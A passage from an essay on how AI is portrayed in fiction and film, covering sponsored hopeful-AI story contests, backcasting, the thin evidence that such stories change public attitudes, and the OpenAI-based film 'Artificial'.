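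If such warnings are advertising, though, they also hurt the company's business. Anthropic kept its strongest model off the general market for about two months. Telling the public that a product might kill everyone also invites bills like the one from Sanders and Casar, which would make building that product a crime. Huang's accusation is as open to suspicions of self-interest as the warnings he attacks, because Nvidia supplies both companies and benefits when people worry less. Outside reviews like Epoch AI's are more useful than guesses about motives, because people can check whether the model can exploit the flaw.

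### Who pays for hopeful stories

Some organizations have responded to gloomy stories about AI by paying for more hopeful ones. The best known is the Future of Life Institute. Its Emilia Javorsky recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". The institute has also funded frightening fiction, including *Slaughterbots*, which it developed.

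| Program | Who pays | What people made | Measured effect on audiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldbuilding Competition | Future of Life Institute | Detailed descriptions of good futures with AI, by mixed teams | None published |
| Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest | Future of Life Institute, with Hollywood, Health & Society and others | Television scripts about fair uses of AI | None published |
| AI on Screen | Google, with the management company Range Media Partners | Short films about people and AI | None published |

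The Worldbuilding Competition required teams to imagine a world in 2045 that was not a dystopia and where *artificial general intelligence*, AI about as capable as people at most tasks, had existed for at least five years. Teams also had to write a timeline from the present to 2045. They imagined a central AI that shares out goods fairly, digital nations without borders, and artificial advisers that argue for peace.

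Planners call this method *backcasting*. They start from a future that people want and ask what would have to happen first, whereas forecasters start from today and ask what will probably happen. If a town wants its hospital to use AI in 2040 with a doctor still responsible for every diagnosis, a liability law might have to be in force by 2035, and trials to show where the AI fails might have to start by 2030. In a participatory version, patients and nurses help choose both the future and the steps toward it.

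Backcasting could help close the imagination gap because it makes people work out the details of a good future. Chubb and colleagues report a similar proposal that young people use forecasting tools to think through the routes to different futures. The method's weakness is that a plausible list of steps does not make the outcome likely. The contest rules also let teams assume that the first powerful AI had turned out well. Asking each team who tested that AI, and what the testers did when it failed a test, would have produced more useful stories.

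The scripts show how hard it is to write about contentment. The winner of the first Blue Sky contest is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally and the first murder in a generation shakes the residents. The writer needed something to go wrong, as Asimov did, and made a person rather than the AI responsible for the violence.

Google's program began in 2025. In one of its first films, *Sweetwater*, Michael Keaton plays a man who returns to his childhood home and finds a hologram of his dead mother. In another, *Lucid*, an unhappy couple try a device that lets them share a dream. The premises are closer to *Her* than to an advertisement. But Google sells AI and chooses which scripts to pay for, so audiences should know who commissioned the films.

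Nobody has shown that any of this changes minds. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Appel and colleagues, in which *Robot and Frank* helped students picture care robots but did not clearly win them over. Scientific American also cites research at the MIT Media Lab, in which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative got more hostile answers from it. The magazine concludes that if fiction trains people to expect the worst from AI, they may get it. But the researchers set those expectations by describing the chatbot's motives just before the conversation, which is very different from watching films over a lifetime. A sponsor could find out more by showing a finished film to half of a group and questioning everyone again some weeks later, which would cost much less than making the film.

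EDRi's *New report unravels AI narratives in sci-fi cinema and TV* (2024) describes how Wikimedia Europe, which campaigns on digital rights, commissioned students in Warsaw to study themes such as rebellion and teamwork with machines. Wikimedia Europe wanted livelier ways to tell its own stories, because digital rights campaigns tend to use insiders' language and sound apologetic.

### A film about the makers

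Studios still make cautionary films about AI. In Gore Verbinski's *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, which reached American cinemas in February 2026, a man from the future recruits the customers of a diner to stop a rogue AI. Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial* is more unusual because it portrays real people. It dramatizes the five days in 2023 when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive and then took him back.

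The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* describes a film that focuses more on people than on science. Three men share the pride and fear of creating AI. Ilya Sutskever, a young scientist, dreams of computers that think for themselves. His teacher, Hinton, wants to know first that they are safe. Altman, whom Andrew Garfield plays as a charming manipulator, pushes the company to grow at the expense of its ideals.

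This is close to what the scholars in Chubb's study wanted. They complained that films hide the designers, and one predicted that the future would be "more like Google than like The Terminator". *Artificial* puts the designers in every scene, and its plot doesn't need a murderous machine. A viewer might leave asking who can overrule the head of an AI company, a question that *The Terminator* rarely prompts.

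Because the film is realistic, it could mislead viewers about OpenAI more easily than the Terminator films mislead them about the Pentagon. The screenwriter, Simon Rich, had to invent private conversations and choose a villain, and viewers who know that the firing happened may assume that the rest did too.

Amazon MGM developed and financed *Artificial*, then reportedly dropped it when it was nearly finished. mxdwn Movies' *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Becomes a Hollywood Story Of Its Own* (2026) notes that Amazon had deepened its business relationship with OpenAI shortly before. Neon, an independent distributor, took over the film for release in American cinemas at Christmas. The A.V. Club finds it easy to see why Amazon might have been uncomfortable, but the evidence that this led Amazon to drop the film is mainly the timing. Timing is also all that connects Biden's film night to his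 executive order. Studios also drop finished films for commercial reasons. An internal message that mentioned OpenAI would be much stronger evidence.

Whatever its reason, Amazon could not keep the film from the public, because another company was free to buy it. A script that a technology company turns down leaves much less trace. As these companies come to own studios and sponsor short films, their decisions about scripts may have more influence on which AI stories the public sees.
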